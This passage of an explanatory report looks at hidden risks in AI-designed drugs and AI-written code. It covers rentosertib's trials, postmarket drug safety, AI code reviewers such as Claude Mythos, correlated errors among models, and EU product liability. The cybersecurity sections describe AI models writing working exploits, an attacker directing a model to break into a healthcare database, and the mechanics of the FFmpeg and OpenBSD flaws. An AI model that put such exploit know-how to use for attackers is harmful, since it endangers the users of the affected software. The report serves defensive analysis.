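| After approval | Possibly thousands of patients, for years | Rare and late harms |

In phases 2 and 3, a computer randomly assigns patients to get either the drug or a *placebo*, a dummy treatment that looks the same. Neither the patients nor their doctors know which one a patient is getting. If the group taking the drug does worse, the drug is the likely reason, and researchers can conclude this without knowing how it caused the harm. After approval, doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and regulators can add warnings or take the drug off the market.

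These methods never depended on understanding the design, so an AI-designed molecule doesn't weaken them the way 15,000 lines of new code a week weaken code review.

### The 12-week trial

Doctors at 22 sites in China tested rentosertib on 71 patients between June 2023 and August 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025. Eighteen patients took 30 mg once a day, 18 took 30 mg twice a day, 18 took 60 mg once a day, and 17 took a placebo.

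The trial mainly tested safety. Of the 54 patients on the drug, 43 (80%) had at least one *adverse event*, meaning any health problem during the trial, whatever its cause. So did 12 of the 17 patients on the placebo (71%). *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial, reports that diarrhoea and abnormal liver function each affected 14.8% of patients, which would be eight of the 54 on the drug. Both problems went away after patients stopped taking it. They were also the main reasons patients stopped early, according to Buntz's *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (2025).

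Rentosertib may not have caused all of these problems. About half the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the standard drugs for IPF, and both can cause gut and liver problems. The groups were too small to show whether those drugs caused the problems on their own or rentosertib made their side effects worse.

To measure benefit, doctors used *forced vital capacity* (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Over the 12 weeks, FVC rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 60 mg group, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.9 to 185.9. In the placebo group it fell by 20.3, with an interval from −116.1 to 75.6. The difference between the groups is therefore about 119 millilitres. Combining the two intervals gives the uncertainty:

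√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130

The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between about −11 and 249 millilitres. That is encouraging, but it doesn't quite rule out chance.

FVC readings also vary a lot. Two patients' readings changed by more than 600 millilitres between their first visit and the start of treatment. In a group of 18, one change that large moves the average by about 33 millilitres, so the researchers repeated the analysis without those two patients.

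Another difficulty was that patients who left early had no final measurement. One analysis estimated the missing values from the remaining data, assuming that patients who left were doing about as well as similar patients who stayed. If some left because the drug was making them ill, this assumption could make the drug look better than it was. Buntz notes that the researchers listed the withdrawals, small groups and short follow-up among the trial's limitations.

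### What other drugs did after week 12

Two other drugs for lung scarring show how quickly a good 12-week result can change. The first, bexotegrast, looked safe in a small trial, with adverse events in 69.7% of patients on the drug and 67.7% of those on the placebo (Healio, 2024). Its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, then recruited about 360 patients for a 52-week trial, which closed at around week 17, according to Clinical Trials Arena. An independent monitoring committee had found more IPF-related adverse events among patients on the drug.

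Those patients' lungs had performed better on the standard measurement, FVC. Fierce Biotech's *Pliant ends lung disease program after assessing rise in adverse events* gives improvements of 72 and 46 millilitres for the two doses. Bexotegrast was having the effect its designers wanted, but Pliant still had to end the IPF programme because of harm that FVC did not measure.

The second drug, pamufetinib, appeared to slow the loss of lung function until week 10, as it had in an earlier trial. HCPLive (2026) reports that the effect reversed after week 16, too late for a 12-week trial to detect, and that patients on pamufetinib ended up with lower FVC than patients on standard treatment alone.

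The three drugs work in different ways, so neither case is evidence about whether rentosertib is safe. But both show that the phase 3 trial has to answer questions that the first 12 weeks left open. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that, to reach phase 3 sooner in China, Insilico skipped phase 2b, the stage in which developers usually test doses on a larger group before the final trial.

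### What 320 patients can reveal

The phase 3 trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast patients' FVC declines over the year, and the most important secondary measure is the time until their disease worsens. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company expects to enrol the last patient by November 2028, have first results by December 2029 and, if all goes well, win approval by September 2030.

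How much the trial can reveal about safety depends on how many of the 320 get the drug. Insilico's announcement doesn't give the ratio. If it is half, 160 patients will take rentosertib. By the rule of three, a harm that none of them suffers could still affect up to:

3 ÷ 160 ≈ 1.9% of patients

If two-thirds take the drug, the limit falls to 1.4%. If half take it but a fifth of them drop out early, it rises to 2.3% for harms that need most of a year to develop.

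Liver damage is the obvious example because it is already a concern from the 12-week trial. A drug that causes mild, reversible liver problems in many people may cause liver failure in a few. If rentosertib caused liver failure in one patient in 2,000, the chance of at least one case among 160 patients would be about 8%.

The rule of three also assumes that researchers would recognise the harm. This assumption is reasonable for liver failure, but not for illnesses that elderly patients often get anyway. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial confirmed that it caused heart attacks and strokes. Patients on Vioxx had about 1.5 such events per 100 people per year, compared with 0.8 on the placebo. In a one-year trial with 160 people in each group, those rates would produce two or three events on the drug and one on the placebo, a difference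 too small to distinguish from chance.

### Harms that take longer than the trial

Larger trials would solve both of these problems, but they would not reveal a harm that takes years to develop. The expected number of cases in a one-year trial is the number of people on the drug multiplied by the chance that the harm appears within a year, so if that chance is zero, a larger trial would still find no cases.

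| Type of harm | Expected cases among 160 people in one year | Among 16,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Affects 1 person in 1,000, within weeks | 0.16 | 16 |
| Affects 1 in 10, at random times, after four years on average | 3.5 | 354 |
| Affects 1 in 10, but never before the third year | 0 | 0 |

The synthetic hormone DES is a tragic example of the last type. From the 1940s, doctors gave it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom were by then in their teens or early twenties. A one-year trial of a million pregnant women would not have found any cases. With a delay that long, the legal deadline for claiming compensation can also pass before the harm is discovered.

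Insilico does plan to follow some patients for longer. Those who finish the 52 weeks can choose to continue on rentosertib until the company applies for approval, which it hopes to do in March 2030. By then, the first patients could have taken the drug for three and a half years and the last for about 16 months. But the extension has no placebo group, so if a patient's health declines in the third year, doctors may be unable to tell whether the drug or the disease is responsible.

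For people with IPF, a harm that takes ten years to appear may be an acceptable risk, because few of them would otherwise live that long. The risk would be harder to accept if healthier people took the drug. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told Proffitt that IPF is a "gateway indication" and that TNIK could matter in more than 60 conditions. The ultimate aim is to treat ageing, and people might take such a drug for decades. Insilico sees TNIK's many roles in the body as an advantage for this purpose, but they also mean that doctors would have to look for side effects in more places.

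The company has several other drugs that act on TNIK. If blocking TNIK for years damages some organ, all of them may cause that damage. This would be a common-cause flaw in the choice of target, which better chemistry could not remove.

### How often approved drugs turn out to have new risks

The best figures on safety problems found after a drug's approval come from *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Nicholas Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017). The study followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. AI didn't design these drugs, so the results are a baseline for human design.

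By February 2017, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one new safety event. For half of those drugs, the first event came more than 4.2 years after approval, and for a quarter it came after more than six years. Most events were warnings:

- 61 were new *boxed warnings*, the most prominent kind on a US drug label.
- 59 were safety communications, in which the FDA alerts doctors and the public to a risk.
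- Three were withdrawals from the market.

The trials behind these approvals help explain the delay. Most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial is longer but also quite small.

The 4.2-year figure measures when the FDA acted, and patients may have been harmed for much of that time. Downing also told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the study can't show whether regulators are finding the right number of problems. A harm still mistaken for ordinary illness would not be in the data. Longer follow-up finds more problems. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study that put a drug's chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal at 20% over 25 years, with half of the new boxed warnings coming in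 the first seven years.

In Downing and colleagues' study, drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit, had safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. More recently, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 had safety actions a median of 2.2 years later. That count can't be compared with the 32% because it includes additions to the ordinary warnings on a label. Only six of the 52 got a new boxed warning, and companies withdrew two for safety reasons.

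Regulators can require follow-up studies as well as rely on reports. The FDA required at least one for 97 of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. But the required work can be a laboratory study or the completion of an existing trial. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found that for 37 of the same 110 drugs, the FDA required no new clinical study and the company promised none.

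If rentosertib is approved in September 2030 and has a hidden risk of this kind, the first warning would come in late 2034, assuming a typical delay. That would be about 15 years after an AI system picked out TNIK.

### Zasocitinib and the meaning of "AI-designed"

Zasocitinib, another drug that is arguably AI-designed, is much closer to reaching patients. Made by the Japanese company Takeda, it treats psoriasis, a skin disease, by blocking a protein called TYK2. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA has begun a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients by week 16, versus 14% for Sotyktu, an existing TYK2 drug.

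Takeda has phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 patients. If between half and all of them took zasocitinib, a harm that occurred in none of those who took it would affect at most 0.1% to 0.2% of patients, about a tenth of the limit that rentosertib's trial can set. Doctors have also prescribed a rival drug, Sotyktu, since 2022, so they will have more than four years of evidence about blocking TYK2 by the time the FDA decides on zasocitinib. There is no such evidence for rentosertib's target, TNIK, because the purpose of using AI was to choose a target that nobody had tried.

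Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. pharmaphorum's *Insilico ends 2025 with $293m Hong Kong IPO* calls it AI-designed and mentions its phase 3 success, which came before rentosertib's phase 3 trial began. Yet Insilico describes its own trial as the world's first in phase 3 for a "generative AI-driven innovative drug". Both descriptions can be true if "generative" excludes drugs designed the way zasocitinib was. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed zasocitinib largely by simulating the physics of how molecules bind to TYK2, with some help from machine learning. Other companies were already pursuing that target. For rentosertib, Insilico used AI to pick the target and to propose the molecule.

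The FDA doesn't need to settle what counts as an AI-designed drug, since it judges the drug on its trial results. The definition matters more to anyone who later wants to know whether AI-designed drugs have more hidden risks than others. They should settle it before the harms appear, or companies will be able to call a drug AI-designed only if it succeeds. Even then, the answer will come slowly. At the rate Downing and colleagues found, about three drugs in a group of ten would have a safety event within ten years of approval, but chance alone could easily make the number anywhere from one to six.

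### More candidates, the same patients and years

AI has so far sped up only the first part of drug development. After that, Zhavoronkov said, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." On Insilico's timetable, rentosertib will take nearly 11 years from the choice of target to approval, including about a year and a half for the AI-assisted design. If AI had designed the molecule in an afternoon, patients would get the drug in early 2029 instead of September 2030.

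Faster design produces more candidates. Insilico has nominated 31 others and has permission to test 13 of them on people. Only candidates for the same disease compete for patients. Beijing Tide Pharmaceutical is recruiting 508 people for a phase 3 trial in IPF, according to DecenTrialz, a directory of clinical trials. *Confirmatory Clinical Study of HEC585 Tablets in Patients With IPF* lists 472 for a drug from Sunshine Lake Pharma, and Syfrah (2026) lists 420 for a third drug. Including rentosertib's, the trials total 1,720 patients.

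Millions of people have IPF, but far fewer are eligible for a trial, willing to join and close to a hospital that runs one. Insilico expects to take 26 months to recruit the 320 patients it needs. If AI produced ten such drugs and hospitals recruited at the same rate, filling ten trials of that size would take almost 22 years. Dividing 320 patients among the ten trials instead would leave about 16 people on each drug, and a harm that none of them suffered could still affect 17% of patients.

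Researchers can test several drugs with fewer patients by comparing them all with one shared placebo group. Testing ten drugs in separate trials with 160 people in each group takes 3,200 patients, while a shared trial takes 1,760. AI may also help developers drop weak candidates earlier. Insilico already uses its own software to predict trial results, though a company that relies on one set of AI tools both to design drugs and to choose among them may repeat the same mistake in both tasks. Neither approach lets a one-year trial detect harms that take three years to appear.

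A shortage of trial capacity at least keeps untested drugs off the market, whereas developers can merge unread code the same day. But the wait harms patients, especially those with a disease that kills within a few years, and they have good reason to press for smaller trials and earlier approval. If regulators agree, more of the checking will happen after approval.

That part of the system is harder to scale. In Downing and colleagues' study, the FDA approved about 22 new drugs a year, and about seven of each year's drugs later had a safety event. The typical delay was 4.2 years, so roughly 30 drugs on the market at any time had a serious risk that regulators had not yet announced. With ten times as many approvals, there would be about 300.

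Downing suggested looking for harms sooner by linking medical records, insurance claims and patient registries. Computers can search these records for many drugs at once, but each drug still needs enough users for a rare harm to be noticed. If 100,000 people take one drug and it seriously harms one in 5,000, there will be about 20 cases. If the same people are split evenly among ten drugs with the same risk, each drug will have about two cases, which doctors could easily attribute to chance. When the ten drugs share a target and the harm comes from blocking it, investigators can pool the reports and recover all 20 cases. To do this, regulators would need a record of which drugs share a target and which AI system proposed that target.

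## AI systems as reviewers of code

A software flaw, unlike a drug's late side effects, is there from the day the code is delivered, so a good enough reviewer could find it at once. In 2026, AI models began finding flaws that people had missed for decades.

The best-documented case involves Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a month of searching for flaws in widely used software.

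| Software | Age of the flaw | What an attacker could do | Reported scale of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crash a machine over the internet | 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| FreeBSD, a related operating system | 17 years | Take full control of a server that shares files | Several hours, covering hundreds of files |
| FFmpeg, a library that decodes video | 16 years | Crash the program | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 |

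The searches also found other flaws, including several dozen in OpenBSD, so each OpenBSD finding cost several hundred dollars on average. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The researchers used the same simple procedure for each program:

1. They put the program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection.
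2. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. A file that only defined constants would score 1, and one that handled data from the internet might score 5.
3. Separate copies of the model each took one file, starting with the most suspicious, and looked for a vulnerability. They read the code, guessed what might go wrong and ran the program to test the guess.
4. If a copy found something, it wrote a report with a demonstration attack. Another copy then judged whether the flaw was real and important.

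In almost every case, the researchers gave no help after the first request.

### Why the FFmpeg flaw lasted 16 years

In H.264, a common video format, each frame consists of small blocks of pixels, grouped into *slices*. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes uses the block next to it, but only if both are in the same slice. To check this, it keeps a table with the slice number of every block. The flaw arises in five steps:

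1. Each entry in the table can hold a number from 0 to 65,535.
2. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535, which means "no slice here yet".
3. A separate counter numbers the slices, and nothing stops it from reaching 65,535.
4. An attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices. Counting from zero, the last one is number 65,535.
5. FFmpeg looks up a neighbour that doesn't exist, finds 65,535, and concludes that it belongs to the same slice. It then writes data outside the memory it is allowed to use and crashes.

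The confusing marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it dangerous. Real video has only a few slices per frame, so normal use never came close to the limit.

Researchers had fuzzed FFmpeg with millions of videos, but random changes would almost never produce 65,536 valid slices in one frame. Many fuzzers keep an altered file if it makes the program run new lines of code. The program runs much the same lines for a frame with 1,000 slices as for one with ten, so this test doesn't detect progress toward 65,536.

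Human reviewers had a different difficulty, because the marker and the counter each look reasonable and the mistake appears only when they are considered together. The OpenBSD flaw also depended on two parts of the code. One failed to check where a range of data started, which was normally harmless. The other would crash only if a number was both below one value and above a higher one. This seems impossible, but the computer's numbers wrap round when they get too large, and the missing check let an attacker choose one that passed both tests.

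Carlini and colleagues think the main advantage of AI is scale. A model can examine nearly every important file, including those that people skip because they assume somebody has already checked them.

### How many of the reports are real

Memory errors like FFmpeg's are easy to confirm because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a running program uses memory it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues had found no false alarms in the FFmpeg work using this check. They had earlier sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real.

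Logic errors are harder to confirm. A login page may let in the wrong user without doing anything that an automatic tool would recognise as forbidden, so a person has to judge whether the behaviour is wrong.

Anthropic pays outside security firms to check some of the model's findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 9.4% to be false alarms and confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. According to Anthropic (2026), by 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities, and 5.8% were false alarms.

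These rates are low, but a finding counts as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The firms had also reviewed only 17% of the candidates, prioritizing the most serious, so the rate could be different for the rest.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, is more sceptical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) points to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, but curl's maintainers accepted only one. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

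If 6% of reports were false everywhere, three or more false alarms in five reports would be extremely unlikely. The share was probably higher for curl because its developers had already used other AI tools to fix many bugs, leaving few flaws to find. Suppose a reviewer raises three false alarms whenever it reads a certain program. If it also finds 40 real flaws, 7% of its reports are false. After developers fix those flaws, it may find only one more, and then 75% of its reports are false. Maintainers of the most carefully checked software can therefore expect the highest share of false alarms.

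Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's public list had more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence, because Anthropic may withdraw an entry when it edits the details or learns that somebody else had reported the flaw.

The disagreement about severity is more important. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with Claude's rating on 89% of an earlier set of 198 findings. Maintainers usually know more about how people use their software, so anyone deciding what to fix first should treat the model's ratings with caution.

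### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Known flaws in large open-source projects took people an average of about four years to find and fix. A search that finds half of the remaining flaws in a month does work that would otherwise take people nearly three years. The benefit is greatest for flaws that would have stayed hidden longest, such as the one in OpenBSD.

Finding a flaw ends its latency, but users remain at risk until they install a fix. By 2 November, most of Anthropic's findings had not got that far:

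| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, although Anthropic may have missed some unannounced fixes. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can fix flaws in their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of one Anthropic security product used an AI model to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

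Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that almost none of the flaws had fixes and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has since published details of some findings. For others, it publishes a *hash*, a short code calculated from its report on the flaw. When it later releases the report, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed, but this doesn't show that the flaw is serious.

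Rushing to patch flaws found by AI can cause problems of its own. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, mentions recent outages that appear to result partly from widespread patching of such flaws. The safest time to run an AI reviewer is before release, when developers can correct the code without updating anyone's computer.

### Attackers can search too

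An attacker can run the same kind of search on the same public code. Mythos found the FreeBSD flaw and also wrote a working attack without human help.

Even a published fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was, and many people take time to install it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote successful attacks for more than half of those.

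The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen attackers adopt AI on a large scale. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, describes a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use tools that let an AI model search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Security teams originally built such tools to test their own defences. Combined with cheap open models, these tools make attacks faster and more persistent.

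Johnson describes a case in which an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without telling it how to search. After 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that standard precautions would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. These findings therefore aren't evidence that attackers are using AI to discover unknown flaws like the one in OpenBSD. The agency also warned that AI can find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The mistake is then discovered sooner, but by an attacker.

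Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Defenders can't use AI as freely, partly because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. Carlini and colleagues also think attackers could benefit more at first, but they expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually, as happened with fuzzing.

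### When reviewers miss the same defects

Mythos found decades-old flaws in OpenBSD, FreeBSD and FFmpeg, but people wrote that code, and they probably had different blind spots from the model. A model that reviews its own code may repeat the mistake it made when writing it, so Mythos's success with human code doesn't show how well it would find its own errors.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) shows how programmers working separately can make the same mistake. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile to intercept an incoming one.

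The programs were quite reliable. Six programs never failed on the million test inputs, and the average program failed about 700 times. If the failures had been independent, then at these failure rates two or more programs would have failed together on about 130 inputs. They did so on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Some of the students had made the same plausible mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

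Shared mistakes matter just as much for reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of defects. The share that both miss is:

share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Share of all defects missed by both | Defects left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 30% | 3% | 30 |
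| 60% | 6% | 60 |
| 100% (identical blind spots) | 10% | 100 |

Some defects are also harder to find than others. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 defects are easy and each reviewer misses 2% of them, while 100 are hard and each reviewer misses 82%. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but two reviewers together miss about 68 defects, almost all of them hard, instead of the 10 they would miss if their misses were independent. Ten such reviewers would still miss about 14 defects, whereas ten reviewers with fully independent misses would almost certainly find everything.

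AI models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

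That 60% measures how often models agree when both are wrong, while the table of two reviewers needs the rate at which the second is wrong when the first is. The models were also answering exam questions, not reviewing code. The result still matters for oversight, because a person who sees two models give different answers knows that at least one is wrong and can investigate, but gets no such warning when both give the same wrong answer.

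### Making reviewers less alike

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using a reviewer model from another company reduces shared mistakes only a little. In the smaller set, after they allowed for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often than models from different companies. In the larger set, where they also allowed for design and size, the difference was about seven points. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The two best reviewers may therefore miss similar defects.

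A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. A model from Google and one from the company Writer had no publicly known connection, but when both were wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time.

A different kind of tool may help more. FFmpeg's fuzzers ran real code on millions of files but couldn't analyze what an unusual combination of values would do, while Mythos could reason about it. A fuzzer can find a crash by chance that no reader would think of, and AI agents can run fuzzers, as one did when it attacked lean-zip. A proof can rule out a whole class of errors if the specification is right.

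Running the program to check each finding also helps. If a model wrongly claims that a file causes a crash, testing the program with that file will expose the mistake. Because a machine can discard most wrong findings this way, it is practical to let an AI reviewer report weak suspicions. A reviewer that reports more suspicions will probably miss fewer defects.

But a confirmation test can only check a defect that somebody has reported, so it won't catch one that both reviewers overlook. Running the program also won't expose a misread requirement, such as the healthcare practice's ten-year rule for keeping records. Giving the reviewer the rule may help more with that kind of defect than adding another model.

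### How many defects an AI reviewer misses

A false-alarm rate measures how many of a reviewer's reports are wrong, but not how many defects the reviewer missed. To count those, researchers need code whose defects they already know.

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the same code. On naturally occurring errors, graders preferred its comments to a person's 63% of the time. It also invented problems, but people working with it invented fewer and caught about as many bugs as it did alone. CriticGPT was an early AI reviewer and is now far behind current models.

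Tests with old, published flaws are less informative now, because a model may have read about them during training. Carlini and colleagues therefore prefer to look for unknown flaws in real software. A model can't have memorized those, but nobody knows how many there were to find. Researchers can also plant defects, as Dissanayake and colleagues did to test people.

Comparing an older model with a newer one gives a rough idea of what the older one missed. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. If most of those 271 were already in version 148, Opus 4.6 missed about 90% of the flaws now known, even though all 112 Firefox bugs it reported in Carlini and colleagues' test were real. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, which may explain some of the difference,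 and nobody yet knows how many flaws Mythos missed.

The overlap between two reviewers can also suggest how many defects remain, using a method that ecologists use to count fish:

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

If two reviewers each find 90 defects, with 81 in common, the estimated total is 90 × 90 ÷ 81 = 100. Together they have found 99, so about one remains.

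This works only if the reviewers' misses are independent. In the example with 900 easy defects and 100 hard ones, each reviewer finds 900 defects, about 868 of which the other also finds. The formula gives a total of about 933. The reviewers have found 932 between them, so the formula again implies that only one defect remains, when there are about 68.

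## The EU Product Liability Directive and harm that appears late

If human and AI reviewers all miss a defect, the first person to discover it may be somebody it injures. Companies that may have to compensate that person have a reason to look for defects themselves. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets the rules for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a member state misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company. Judges then have to interpret existing national law as closely to the directive as they can.

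Products sold before the new directive applies stay under a 1985 law, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Nearly all the AI-written software sold so far was sold under that law.

### Who pays, and for which losses

Under the directive, an injured person has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires, but doesn't have to show that anybody was careless. The manufacturer is liable, and a company counts as the manufacturer if it makes a product, has somebody else design or make it, or sells it under its own name. A company that sells a medical pump under its own name therefore can't avoid liability on the grounds that an AI system wrote the software.

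If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's official representative. If neither exists, the company that stores and ships the goods is liable. The maker of a defective component is liable too. The claimant can recover the full amount from any of the liable companies.

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet. It also covers digital files that control machines such as 3D printers, so a rocket engine file from LEAP 71's software would be a product if the company sold it. The directive exempts free open-source software developed outside any business, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

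The supplier of a coding agent is harder to hold liable. An AI system is a product, but the agent that wrote a pump's code isn't a component of the pump. The patient would have to argue that the agent was defective and caused the injury through the code it wrote, and no court has yet ruled on that argument. The pump maker will probably pay, even if the agent made the same mistake for hundreds of other companies.

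Only individuals can claim, and only for some kinds of loss:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A pump's software gives a patient an overdose | Yes |
| A backup program destroys somebody's family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| The same program destroys a clinic's patient records | No, because the clinic uses them for its work |
| A payroll program underpays staff | No, because the loss is purely financial |
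| A flaw like Heartbleed exposes passwords | No, though data-protection law may help |
| A cracked rocket engine destroys a company's satellite | No, because the satellite is business property |

The directive therefore puts little pressure on companies that make business software, although their contracts with customers may.

### Proving a defect in code that nobody has read

The claimant normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. That would be nearly impossible for a patient facing a million lines of code that even the maker has never read. So once the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it has. For AI-written software, this could include the agent's instructions and logs, the test results and any warnings from AI reviewers. Judges can protect trade secrets and can require the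 company to present technical evidence in an easily understood form.

A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a safety law meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of the defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. When proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

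Harm that appears late is difficult to prove even with this help. Suppose 2% of similar patients develop kidney failure anyway, and a faulty pump raises the figure to 3%. Among 10,000 users, about 300 will develop kidney failure, and the pump will have caused about 100 of those cases. The chance that the pump caused any one patient's illness is therefore about one in three. If a court takes "likely" to mean more than 50%, all 300 claims could fail.

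Once one unit has been proved defective, a court may treat others from the same production series as defective without examining them. This would help owners of products with a flaw like the Pentium's, which was identical in every chip. It probably wouldn't help the owner of a different device whose software came from the same coding agent, even if both devices contain the same mistake.

### When the right to claim runs out

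A claimant has to meet two time limits. The first is three years from when the claimant knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The second, the *expiry period*, runs regardless of what the claimant knows. It normally ends ten years after the individual unit went on the market, but extends to 25 years if the claimant couldn't sue in time because the injury was slow to appear.

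In a hypothetical case, an implanted pump runs AI-written software that contains a rounding error. The pump delivers slightly too much of a drug, which slowly damages the patient's kidneys.

| Date | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The maker supplies the pump to a hospital | The expiry period begins |
| September 2027 | A surgeon implants it | None |
| March 2037 | Ten years have passed | Ordinary claims expire |
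| June 2040 | The patient first has symptoms | A claim is still possible because the injury was slow to appear |
| May 2042 | Investigators trace the damage to the software | The three years begin |
| May 2045 | Three years have passed | The patient's time to sue ends |
| March 2052 | 25 years have passed | All claims expire |

If the investigators had taken until May 2050, the patient would have had only 22 months to sue.

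The extension to 25 years requires a latent injury, not just a latent defect. Many older programs store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a format that reaches its maximum on 19 January 2038. Suppose the coding agent copied this format, and the pump delivers a month's dose at once when the maximum is reached. The defect has been there since 2027, but the injury is immediate, so on a literal reading the patient's right to compensation expired ten months earlier. The right would also have expired for anyone else injured that day by a product that went on the market before 19 January 2028, however many products shared the mistake.

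A patient whose kidneys failed in 2036 could also be too late to claim if doctors didn't suspect the pump until 2042, because the injury was visible within ten years and only its cause was hidden. No court has interpreted these words yet, and judges may read them more generously. The patient may also have a negligence claim under national law, but would have to prove fault.

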